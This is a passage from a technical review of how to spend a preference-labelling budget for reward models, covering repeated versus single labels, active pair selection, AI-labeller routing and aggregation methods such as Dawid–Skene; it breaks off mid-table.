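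The earlier *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) similarly reports that classifiers often become more accurate when they learn from items that each have one noisy label. It adds that relabelling can be worthwhile, depending on how flexible the classifier is, how accurate the workers are and how large the budget is.

Sheng and colleagues found that adding labels to existing examples worked better in some cases and labelling new examples worked better in others. They took 12 datasets with known answers, flipped labels at random and trained decision trees, which classify an item through a series of simple tests. In one dataset, the task was to predict whether a mushroom was edible. When labels were 60% accurate and the tree already had 100 examples, adding labels to those examples worked better, but when labels were 80% accurate and the tree started with 50 examples,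 labelling new ones did.

The mushroom task is unusually favourable to repeated labels because a decision tree can learn it perfectly from a modest number of correctly labelled examples. After that point, new examples add little, and label noise limits the tree's accuracy. Sheng and colleagues explain their results by the slope of the learning curve. In their account, single labels are hard to beat while accuracy is still rising steeply with more examples. A reward model for open-ended answers has to score many kinds of prompt and answer, so its accuracy is probably still rising steeply at 10,000 pairs.

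In another experiment, Sheng and colleagues assumed that obtaining an item cost three times as much as labelling it. When labels were 60% accurate, five labels per item beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. An item with one label costs 4 units and an item with five costs 8, so single labelling buys twice as many items. Doubling the items is worth a factor of √2, or about 1.41, whereas taking the majority vote of five labels at that accuracy multiplies the signal by 1.83. Five labels per item would therefore also be the better choice by the arithmetic for test sets.

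Other studies hold the items fixed and vary only how their labels are used, so they can't show whether labelling new items would have been a better use of the budget. They do show how quickly the value of further labels can fall. In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each. With ordinary training, majority votes of 3 labels produced 80.9% accuracy and votes of 49 produced 81.7%. However, under 10% of the annotators' labels were wrong, so voting had little to correct.

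Wei and colleagues conclude that training on each label separately works better than training on the majority vote when labels are very noisy or each item has few labels. Their evidence on human labels is weak. On a larger image dataset, with three labels per image and an 18% error rate, training on separate labels scored 89.8% and training on majority votes scored 89.5%. A significance test across three training methods gave a p-value of 0.71, which is no evidence of a difference.

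*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) mathematically analyses a learner that scores items with a linear formula, assuming annotators choose according to the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If training uses all m labels on each of n items, the variance of the learned direction falls in proportion to 1/(nm). Only the total number of labels matters, so the three ways of dividing 30,000 judgements would give the same variance. If training uses only the majority's choice, the variance falls roughly as 1/(n√m). For a fixed total number of labels, majority votes of three would then leave about 1.7 times as much variance as single labels, although the square-root rule is only approximate when m is this small.

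The tie depends on there being many more items than features the model must learn. For a large language model, 30,000 pairs may not be enough, since a new pair can contain a kind of answer that no other pair does. This would explain why new items had a clear advantage in Chen and colleagues' experiments but have none in the theory. The theory also suggests that a team with several labels per pair loses information if it keeps only the majority's choice.

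The studies tested different conditions, so they disagree less than they appear to. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, repeated labels worked better when annotators were close to guessing, when items were expensive, or when the model had little left to learn from new items. Single labels worked better in the comparison that used human labels, language models and items that cost nothing, which are the usual conditions for training a reward model.

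### When repeated labels are worth buying

Collecting several labels per pair most obviously makes sense when annotators are very noisy, but preference data may rarely be that noisy overall. Two annotators who are each right 60% of the time would agree on only 52% of pairs. The lowest agreement rate in the previous section was 61.7%, which implies an accuracy of about 74%. Some kinds of pair could still be much noisier than the average.

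Expensive pairs are a stronger reason. Let c be the cost of producing a pair, measured in judgements. A pair with one label then costs 1 + c and a pair with three costs 3 + c. At 75% accuracy, votes of three are the better choice for comparing models if

1.375 > √[(3 + c)/(1 + c)]

This holds when c is more than about 1.25. The threshold is only a rough guide for training, since it comes from the test-set argument. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset and the reward models trained on it, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. If one judgement costs $0.40, repeat labels become worthwhile when a pair costs more than about $0.50 to produce. Two short chat answers normally cost far less than that, but two attempts at a long programming task could cost more.

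A team short of prompts can still get new pairs by having the policy write more answers to each prompt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tested whether doing this for a reward model's test set means that accuracy on the set better predicts the quality of a policy optimised against that model. It used simulated annotators and a fixed number of comparisons. More answers per prompt improved the prediction for best-of-n sampling, but the benefit faded quickly when the number of comparisons was small. They made no significant difference for policies trained with reinforcement learning. A team that has run out of prompts may therefore reach a point where another label on an existing pair is as useful as another answer.

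Repeats can also help when the reward model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the pattern behind the labels. For example, suppose a reward model's only input is the length of an answer. In 40% of pairs the longer answer is better, and annotators choose it 95% of the time. In the other 60% the shorter answer is better, and annotators choose it 75% of the time. With single labels, the longer answer is chosen in 53% of cases, so the model learns to score longer answers higher, however many labels are collected, and is right on only 40% of pairs. With a majority vote of three labels per pair, the longer answer is chosen in 49% of cases, so the model learns to score shorter answers higher and is right on 60%.

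The example is artificial, but Dorner and Hardt cite a 2025 paper by Cheng and Duchi showing that voting can lead to the right answer in some cases where learning from the separate labels can't. Still, repeated labels are not always the better choice when the model is misspecified. In the model of Cheng, Asi and Duchi, when the assumed link between scores and choices is wrong, extra labels on the same items stop helping unless training uses the majority vote. Even with the vote, three labels per item reduce the variance by a factor of only about 1.7, while three times as many items would reduce it by a factor of 3.

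Audits need repeated labels because their purpose is to check whether particular labels are right. If each annotator is right 75% of the time, nine must vote for the majority to reach 95% accuracy on a single pair. Nine labels per pair would be far too expensive for a whole training set, but may be reasonable for a few hundred pairs used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

A dataset with one label per pair also can't show where annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares reward models trained on majority votes with reward models trained on every annotator's label, which requires several labels per pair. Even three labels give only a rough estimate of disagreement on any one pair. If people are evenly split, all three labels will match a quarter of the time. Repeat labels on a random sample of pairs are enough to estimate how common disagreement is, and Dorner and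 Hardt recommend collecting some at the start of a project to find out whether the instructions are ambiguous.

### What preference datasets do

The number of labels used per pair varies in practice. MultiPref, a public preference dataset, has four labels for each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on one randomly chosen MultiPref label per pair to imitate typical RLHF data collection. It uses majority votes for testing, although Dorner and Hardt's theorem suggests that single labels on more pairs would rank models better.

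Other teams pay for several labels on every pair. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators grade each pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. They averaged the three most similar grades, then dropped 10% of pairs because even those three grades were far apart and 22% because the average was near zero. This left 7,118 pairs, which implies that they started with roughly 10,000 and paid for roughly 30,000 to 50,000 judgements, about the same as the budget in the worked example.

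After Wang and colleagues removed the outlying grades and the disputed pairs, agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing them was bound to raise agreement, so a better sign of the labels' quality is that a reward model trained with them ranked first among more than 140 on the benchmark RewardBench in October 2024.

Wang and colleagues note that models trained on HH-RLHF scored below 60% on a hard part of RewardBench, while a model trained on their own earlier HelpSteer2 ratings scored above 80%, even though HH-RLHF has about 160,000 training pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 290,000 carefully curated pairs, under 2% of a larger collection, were enough for a small reward model to beat the previous best open one. These results show that careful data collection matters. They don't show that a second or third label on the same pair is the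 best use of a labelling budget, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers, instructions and filtering.

Voting is common in other fields as well. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found that most of those that settled disagreements used majority vote. This shows common practice, but many of these researchers may have wanted an accurate reference set more than the best training data for the money.

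No published experiment appears to compare one label per pair with several at equal cost, either for reward models or for policies trained against them. Researchers could run a small one with MultiPref by training one reward model on 3,000 pairs with one label each and another on 1,000 pairs with three labels each, then optimising a policy against each model. The policy step matters because a reward model can score well on a test set and still fail under optimisation, and adding more comparisons may improve test scores and policies by different amounts.

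Until someone runs that experiment, the most relevant evidence for a mixed design comes from Chen and colleagues. They used 10,000 of their 12,000 annotations for single labels, trained a model, and then collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 items with the highest training loss. This beat using all 12,000 annotations for single labels by an average of 0.1 to 0.7 points, depending on the task. When they chose the items for relabelling at random, a mid-sized model did worse on all four tasks than with single labels alone. Sheng and colleagues also found that targeting helps. Across their 12 datasets at 60% label accuracy, average accuracy was 79.5% when extra labels went to the most uncertain items and 73.7% when they were spread evenly.

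In *Re-Active Learning*, Lin, Mausam and Weld later developed a more thorough method for choosing, as labelling proceeds, between relabelling an old item and labelling a new one. Chen and colleagues considered it impractical for large models because it involves retraining after every annotation. At a day per training run, 12,000 annotations would take more than 30 years.

A cautious plan for the 29,200 judgements left after the pilot would be to label 24,400 new pairs once and reserve 4,800 judgements, enough to give 2,400 of those pairs two more labels each. The reserve is about one-sixth of the budget, the same share that Chen and colleagues held back. It may help less here than it did for them, because many preference pairs with a high loss will be near ties, and two more labels do little to settle a near tie.

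## Choosing which pairs people label and which labels AI supplies

A language model can write far more pairs than the 24,400 in the team's plan, so the team has to decide which pairs its annotators see and whether an AI system should label some of the others.

### Why random pairs waste labels

A game between a chess champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's strength, because the result was never in doubt. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this comparison to explain why some pairs are poor value. They measure a pair's value by its Fisher information, a standard measure of how far an observation should narrow down an unknown quantity. If answers differ in only one feature, the information from one label is

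information = d² × p(1 − p)

where d is the difference in that feature and p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. The term p(1 − p) is largest when the choice is an even bet, but d² is close to zero when the answers are nearly identical. The table below assumes that one unit of the feature adds one unit of reward, so p follows from the Bradley–Terry model.

| Difference in reward | Annotators who pick the better answer | Information from one label |
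|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

In this example, a label is most informative when 92% of annotators would pick the better answer. Such a label is over twice as informative as one on a pair that splits annotators 73 to 27, and about seven times as informative as one on a pair that splits them 62 to 38.

Real reward models use many features, so two very different answers can score about the same. For example, one might be accurate but curt and the other friendly but vague. Such pairs are especially valuable because the annotator's choice shows how much accuracy matters relative to tone.

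### Selecting pairs step by step

Shen and colleagues turn the formula into a repeating procedure:

1. Draw 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs.
2. Run the answers through the current reward model. Record its prediction for each pair and the features it computes just before the final score.
3. Choose the batch of pairs that carries the most information as a whole. The measure is the determinant of a matrix that adds up the information from each pair. It is large when the pairs differ from one another in many directions, so a batch of near-copies does badly.
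4. Have annotators label the batch, retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and start again.

Shen and colleagues compared D-optimal design, a method for choosing which pairs to label, with other selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters generated the answers, and existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human annotators. For the same number of labels, D-optimal selection produced reward models that ranked new answers more accurately and were better at picking the best of 500. Its results also varied less than those of the other rules, including one that chose only the pairs whose predicted preference was closest to 50–50. The paper presents these gains as learning curves, not as a number of labels saved.

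Small batches worked better than large ones but required more frequent retraining. Retraining took only minutes because the reward model was a small network on top of fixed features. It would take much more compute if the reward model were a full language model, and batches of 500 would require 49 rounds for 24,400 pairs. The method also depends on approximations. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, researchers have not fully studied how good these are when the reward model is a deep network.

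In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) report a much larger saving. They simulated 100 items with hidden quality scores and tried to recover the scores from noisy comparisons. Their method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar records. The first round pairs items at random. Later rounds use the results so far to find pairs with a high p(1 − p), and the tournament stops when no informative pairs remain. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better.

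That is about 86% fewer comparisons, but the simulation favours the method. A hundred items form only 4,950 distinct pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair more than three times on average. The tournament also ranks only the items entered in it, whereas a reward model has to score answers that were not in its training data. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their method as a way to collect better data for a reward model, but they did not train a language model with it. Ranking 100 answers per prompt at this rate would take all 30,000 judgements for 12 prompts.

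### Picking the best of several answers

Another way to get informative pairs is to show an annotator N answers to a prompt, ask for the best one, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that raising N widens the score gap the reward model learns between better and worse answers, so the ranking can survive larger estimation errors. But the winners increasingly come from the very top of the range, leaving few comparisons between middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful.

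The test used prompts from UltraFeedback, and an existing reward model chose the winners. With 16 answers generated per prompt (N = 16), 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with two answers per prompt (N = 2). The larger N needed a quarter as many pairs but twice as many generated answers in total.

Whether this saves human effort depends on how the annotator finds the winner. A knockout tournament needs N − 1 comparisons, because each one eliminates one answer. Pukdee and colleagues say it takes at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. With N = 16, the annotator makes 15 comparisons per prompt and 30,720 in total, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. Their analysis also assumes that the annotator always finds the best answer. If each comparison is right 75% of the time, the best of 16 answers wins all four rounds only 32% of the time.

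A large N therefore makes sense when people can quickly pick out the winner, which Pukdee and colleagues suggest they can do with images. For long text answers, a team that counts individual judgements would do better with ordinary pairs.

The mix of answers also affects accuracy. On safety data, adding more low-scoring answers to the pool improved it, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Pukdee and colleagues explain that mediocre answers fall between harmful and acceptable ones, and that a safety reward model most needs to learn to tell those two apart.

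### How selection compares with random choice

The Swiss tournament favours close contests, but *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found in a large experiment that pairs with a wide gap in quality worked better. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and a group of small reward models estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. Two new methods then paired an answer that was plausibly very good with one that was plausibly very bad. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from standard methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

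A wide gap has an advantage that the formula for information omits. Melikidze and colleagues trained policies as well as reward models, and a policy may learn more from a clear contrast between good and bad answers than from a precise estimate of the difference between two similar ones. Labels on wide-gap pairs are also less likely to be wrong, though that probably mattered less here than it would with human labellers, because a large language model supplied the labels.

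*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit when using DPO to train models with up to 7 billion parameters and collecting new AI labels as each policy changed. The selection method chose the prompts on which the policy's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest predicted gaps. It did not significantly improve win rates over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma 2B, whose scores on general benchmarks collapsed in some runs with random pairs but stayed level with selected pairs.

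The two experiments may have had different results because their pairs came from different sets of answers. When the answers come from 30 models of varying quality, some pairs are much more useful than others. Answers from a single policy are more alike, and Oh and colleagues suggest that a random sample is already informative. They tested only one selection method, so a different one might have done better.

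All of these experiments used simulated annotators or AI labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also tested labels from crowdworkers, but on simulated control tasks such as navigating a maze rather than on language. None of its selection methods beat random choice with those labels. This may be partly because selecting surprising or uncertain pairs can favour pairs that people find confusing.

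A team could test whether selecting pairs helps on its own data by labelling 2,000 selected pairs and 2,000 random ones, training a reward model on each set, and comparing the two models on randomly chosen test pairs. Test pairs chosen by the selection method would not represent ordinary prompts.

### Sending only some pairs to people

Routing methods send some pairs to people and the rest to an AI labeller. Two examples are HyPER (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) and RLTHF, or reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025).

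In RLTHF, a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on those labels. The team then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice. GPT-4o is usually right about the pairs at the top. Further down, its labels increasingly conflict with the pattern the reward model has learned from all the others, which suggests they are wrong. The team reverses the labels that conflict most and has people label the pairs ranked just above those.

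The next reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels that look reliable. The team repeats each human label several times so that the much larger number of AI labels doesn't outweigh the human ones. After about five rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

Xu and colleagues needed human labels for only 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of a dataset of Reddit summaries. On HH-RLHF, preference accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6%, and on the summaries it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. They then trained policies on the finished labels with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure how often each policy's answers beat those of the model before preference training.

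| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The second and third rows have the same number of human labels, so the difference between them shows the benefit of targeting. Xu and colleagues also improved accuracy by repeating the human labels and dropping doubtful AI ones. With both steps, accuracy on HH-RLHF reached 87.7%, whereas five rounds without them raised it only from 75.0% to 75.8%.

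The accuracy figures are surprisingly high for this dataset. If annotators are right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, even a perfect reward model would match only 75% of their labels. An accuracy of 89.6% suggests that the test labels were much more accurate than that, or that their errors were predictable. If the 6% share held elsewhere, 30,000 human judgements would be enough for a dataset of 500,000 pairs, though a team with noisier annotators should expect worse results.

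### Confident labels from a small model

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found that labels from a very small model could train better policies than human labels did. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, had it label the remaining pairs, and kept the 30% of those pairs on which it was most confident, measured by the gap between its scores for the two answers. A larger policy trained on this subset reached a "gold reward accuracy" of 70.0%, compared with 65.7% for one trained on human labels. With a second family of models, the figures were 66.9% and 60.4%.

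Most of this gain came from dropping pairs, not from changing the labeller. The policy trained on all of the small model's labels scored 66.7%, one point above the policy trained on human labels. Keeping just the confident pairs added 3.3 points. One of the low-confidence pairs in HH-RLHF consists of the answer "You're welcome." twice, so any label on it is noise. Human labels might have done just as well on the confident pairs alone, and showing that the small model was the better labeller would require that comparison.

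"Gold reward accuracy" is the share of test prompts on which an existing reward model scores the trained policy's answer above an answer from the same policy before preference training. The term is also misleading, because the metric doesn't measure agreement with people, and a policy could do well by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. The starting policies differed too, since each had first learned to imitate the answers its own labeller preferred. If Afzali and colleagues compared each policy with its own starting point, the percentages have different baselines.

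The paper also used GPT-4 to judge a version of the method that keeps every pair but gives confident ones more weight. This version also beat human labels on average, although the judge was still an AI. A more serious problem is that the human baseline varies within the paper. For the same two models and the combined HH-RLHF data, human labels scored 64.4% in one table and 71.5% in another. The small model's confident labels scored 67.7%, between the two. The experiment is better evidence for dropping unclear pairs than for replacing annotators.

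Semi-supervised methods also learn from answers that nobody has compared. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) start with a small set of labelled pairs and find the score threshold that best separates winning answers from losing ones. They then label other answers as winners if they score above the threshold and losers if they score below it. Training relies on the real labels at first and gradually gives more weight to the guessed ones. With 1% of UltraFeedback, or roughly 600 pairs, their method beat strong baselines that used 10%.

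UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so this experiment shows a reduction in the number of AI labels needed. Noisier human labels might give a less reliable threshold. Using one threshold for every prompt also assumes that scores are comparable between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't guarantee.

### Many cheap labels or a few expert ones

A team can also spend its money on fewer, better labels. If errors are independent, a label's value is proportional to (2q − 1)², as with the test sets in the previous section. This is 0.25 for an annotator who is right 75% of the time and 0.64 for an expert who is right 90% of the time, so one expert label is worth about 2.6 ordinary ones, and even a perfect label is worth only four. Lee and colleagues put the cost of expert comparisons at $10 to $30 each, far more than four times the price of ordinary labels.

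By this reasoning, experts would rarely be worth the money. But cheap labels often have consistent errors, which do not average out however many labels the team buys. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, a 2024 study from the research group EleutherAI, tested the choice directly. It set the price of a high-quality label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, and trained language models on simple two-way classification tasks, using the weak labels first and the good ones second. The best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

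- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels.
- From $256 to just under $1,024, a mixture was best.
- Above that, it was best to buy only high-quality labels.

A team with very little money can't buy enough good labels to train the model properly, and a team with plenty of money gains nothing from adding weak ones. Between these extremes, weak labels provide much of the early training, and good labels then correct what the model learned from them. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points for the same labelling cost, because it drew on what the model had already learned about the task.

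The dollar thresholds don't apply to preference labels. The prices were arbitrary, and a reward model for open-ended answers probably needs many more examples than a simple classifier, which would move all three regimes towards larger budgets. The order of training is easier to reuse. A team could train its reward model first on a large set of AI labels and then on its human labels.

### Bias in AI labels

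The main objection to AI labels is that they carry the labelling model's biases into the model being trained. Lee and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which an imperfectly aligned model passes on its own preferences and misses subtler human ones. If the labelling model favours long or flattering answers, training on more of its labels will strengthen that bias.

Human labels are also biased, as the length bias in OpenAI's early summarisation work showed. But the goal is usually to satisfy people, so a bias that only the AI labeller has is still an error. A stronger defence of AI labels is that a modest number of human labels can correct a weak AI labeller. Xu and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o mini, which started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on the summaries. After people had labelled 10% of the pairs, the gap on HH-RLHF shrank to 0.4 points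 and the gap on the summaries disappeared.

AI labels can also represent some people's preferences less accurately than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had a model predict the choices of many simulated people from their profiles. Their method then used a limited number of true labels on the comparisons where the predictions were probably worst, giving extra weight to people whom the AI labels served badly and to a group the developer wanted to prioritise. Using true labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the average gap between policies trained only on AI labels and policies trained only on true ones. The preferences were synthetic, so the result shows that targeting can work but doesn't measure how well AI labels represent real groups.

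These replies are weakest against a consistent bias. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers the longer answer, a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference. Its scores will strongly favour those labels, so RLTHF will place the pairs at the top of its ranking, where people rarely look. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, or under 160 pairs in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF. Ding and colleagues use other language models to estimate where the labeller is wrong, which will miss any error that all the models make.

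The team should therefore have people label a random sample of the pairs that the AI system has labelled, without showing them its choices. With 1,000 such pairs, the team could estimate to within about 3 percentage points how often people and the AI system each prefer the longer answer. Several human labels per pair would make the comparison fairer, because random mistakes pull the human rate towards 50% and can make an unbiased AI labeller look biased. The check can't reveal a bias that most annotators share with the AI system.

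## Combining several labels on the same pair

The plan for the 30,000 judgements puts three labels on each of 2,400 pairs, and the pilot puts two on each of 400 more. When those labels conflict, the team must decide what the reward model should learn. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies social choice theory to the control of AI, describes taking the majority label as the more common solution, sometimes with extra weight for annotators who seem reliable. The team could instead keep the conflicting labels and train the reward model on how they split.

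### Four ways to use a 3–2 vote

Suppose five annotators compare answers A and B, and three choose A. Let d be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B.

Under majority vote, the team records A as the winner. The pair then looks exactly like one that all five annotators agreed on, and the loss, −log σ(d), keeps falling as d grows.

Training on the vote share keeps the split. The loss is

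loss = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

which is lowest at d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At that difference the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 60% of annotators will choose A.

The team can also keep all five labels as separate training examples. Their losses add up to five times the vote-share loss, so the best d is still 0.41, but the pair has five times the influence. This matters when pairs have different numbers of labels, as in the team's plan. Vote shares would treat a pair with three votes for A the same as a pair with a single vote for A, since both are 100% for A. Separate examples would give the first pair three times the influence, which is right if the labels are independent.

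The remaining option is to estimate how reliable each annotator is and use that to calculate the probability that A is better. If all five are right 75% of the time, each vote for A multiplies the odds by 3 and each vote for B divides them by 3. Three votes for A and two for B therefore give odds of 3 to 1 that A is better, or a probability of 75%. But if the three who chose A are right only 60% of the time and the two who chose B are right 90% of the time, B is almost certainly better.

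| Procedure | Training target | Best d for this pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | no limit |
| Vote share | 60% A | 0.41 |
| Every label separately | 60% A, with five times the weight | 0.41 |
| Reliability weighting, all annotators 75% accurate | 75% A | 1.10 |
| Reliability weighting, A's voters 60% accurate and B's 90% | 4% A | −3.18 |

The 60% is an estimate of how often annotators choose A. The 75% is the probability that A is the better answer, assuming that one of the two answers is better.

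A team can also draw one of the votes at random each time the pair comes up in training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this has the same expected loss as training on the vote share. They tested it on 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled. Classifiers trained on vote shares or on randomly drawn votes predicted the human shares with a log loss of about 0.51, compared with 0.73 for classifiers trained on majority votes. Accuracy differed by about one percentage point.

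With just five votes per photograph, drawing votes at random did slightly better than using the shares (a log loss of 0.56 against 0.59). Five votes give only a rough estimate of the true share, and a classifier trained directly on that estimate may fit it too closely. The comparison rests on five training runs, so the advantage is tentative.

### Estimating who is reliable

Reliability weighting usually follows a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining error-prone clinical records. It needs no answer key. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels with three possible verdicts: A is better, B is better, or they tie. The calculation runs as follows:

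1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional verdict.
2. For each annotator, count how often they chose A, B or a tie when the verdict was A, and do the same for the other verdicts. The resulting table of probabilities is the annotator's confusion matrix. Also record how common each verdict is overall.
3. For each pair, calculate the probability of each verdict. Start with how common the verdict is, multiply by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave if that verdict were true, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
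4. Recalculate the confusion matrices with these probabilities in place of the provisional verdicts. Return to step 3 and repeat until the numbers settle.

No round can make the observed labels less probable, although the process may stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

The last row of the table above is an example of step 3, assuming that A and B are equally common verdicts and leaving out ties. If A is better, the five votes have probability 0.6³ × 0.1², or 0.00216. If B is better, they have probability 0.4³ × 0.9², or 0.05184. B therefore has a 96% chance of being better, even though A won the vote three to two.

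A confusion matrix also captures habits that a single accuracy figure does not. Someone who always picks the answer on the left gives the same label whichever answer is better, so their vote has no effect on the result. If someone often declares ties to avoid choosing, the matrix gives them a high probability of a tie under every verdict, and their rare choices count for more.

Adding up reliability scores does not work as well. In the example, A's supporters total 3 × 0.6 and B's total 2 × 0.9, so they tie at 1.8. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared the two approaches using simulated annotators. Additive weights barely improved on majority vote, while Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels much better.

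Huang and colleagues take the most probable Dawid–Skene verdict as the label and drop predicted ties. They then multiply each pair's loss by a weight between 0.5 and 1 that rises with annotator agreement, which they measure with additive reliability scores. The example would get the lowest possible weight, even though its verdict has a probability of 96% in the first stage. They report better alignment than standard baselines. However, a smaller weight only reduces a pair's influence. The loss for a 3–2 pair still falls as d grows, whereas using the vote share as the label gives d a definite target.

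Dawid–Skene also needs substantial overlap between annotators. If 50 people shared the 7,200 labels on the team's relabelled pairs equally, each would have 144. Even if the true verdicts were known, each person's accuracy would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently and that all pairs are equally hard.

In practice, Dawid–Skene's probabilities tend to be too extreme. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared stated confidence with actual accuracy on 39 human-labelled datasets. Vote shares were underconfident. A 3–2 vote means 60% support, but the winner is right more often than that if annotators are fairly accurate. Dawid–Skene was overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 12 percentage points for vote shares and 14 for Dawid–Skene.

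Singer and colleagues prove that the calculation in step 3 is perfectly calibrated when its assumptions hold and the annotators' true error rates are known. Shared errors are a likely reason for the overconfidence, because when five people make the same mistake, the formula counts it as five separate pieces of evidence. Fitting a single correction factor reduced Dawid–Skene's gap to about 6 points, but this requires items with known answers, which preference datasets rarely have.

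### Using the policy as another annotator

Most of the team's pairs have only one label, so there is no vote to analyse. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get round this by using the policy's own predictions as a second opinion. Let η be an annotator's estimated reliability, and let p be the probability, according to the policy, that the answer they chose is better. The probability that the label is correct is then

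w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

If the annotator's estimated reliability η is 0.9 and the policy gives the recorded choice a probability p of 0.05, the weight w is 0.32. Training puts 32% of the weight on the recorded choice and 68% on its reverse, so a label with a very low probability under the policy has the opposite of its intended effect. The estimate of the annotator's reliability then moves towards the average of their w values, and the process repeats as the policy trains.

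One label with a very low w came from a task that asked only for a category number. The recorded winner gave the right number and then rambled through a series of invented questions. The loser gave the same number and a two-sentence explanation.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, whose training set has labels from 227 identified annotators. They trained models with ordinary DPO and with the RE-PO version, then evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The length-adjusted win rate was higher with RE-PO, rising from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The gains were similar with a different AI judge.

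It is less clear that the gains came from knowing who gave each label. On a dataset without annotator identities, Cao and colleagues treated all labels as the work of one person, and Mistral-7B still improved from 28.5% to 35.5%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from treating labels as less reliable when the policy assigns them low probability. The 35.5% result depended on an initial reliability of 0.9, and three other starting values gave about 31%. The MultiPref experiment also did not include a comparison with majority vote or Dawid–Skene.

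Using the policy as a judge can also penalise annotators for having unusual preferences. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers, in a group that mostly prefers long ones, will often contradict the policy and get a low reliability score despite making no mistakes. Cao and colleagues prove that their method recovers true reliabilities only if the policy's predictions already match the true preferences, and they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give incorrect labels high confidence.

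### What a majority vote does to the reward

Majority voting changes the scale of the reward even when every annotator shares the same preferences and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose each annotator chooses A with probability p = σ(d). From the formula for a vote of three, the majority chooses A with probability P = 3p² − 2p³. A reward model trained on majority labels learns the difference that matches P:

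D = log[P / (1 − P)]

Since P = p²(3 − 2p) and 1 − P = (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), this becomes

D = 2d + log[(3 − 2p) / (1 + 2p)]

Differentiating shows how much the learned difference grows for each small increase in the true one:

dD/dd = 6 / [(3 − 2p)(1 + 2p)]

The result is 1.5 at a tie, where p is ½, and approaches 2 as p approaches 1.

| Annotators who choose A | Majorities of three that choose A | True difference | Learned difference | Ratio |
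|---|---|---|---|---|
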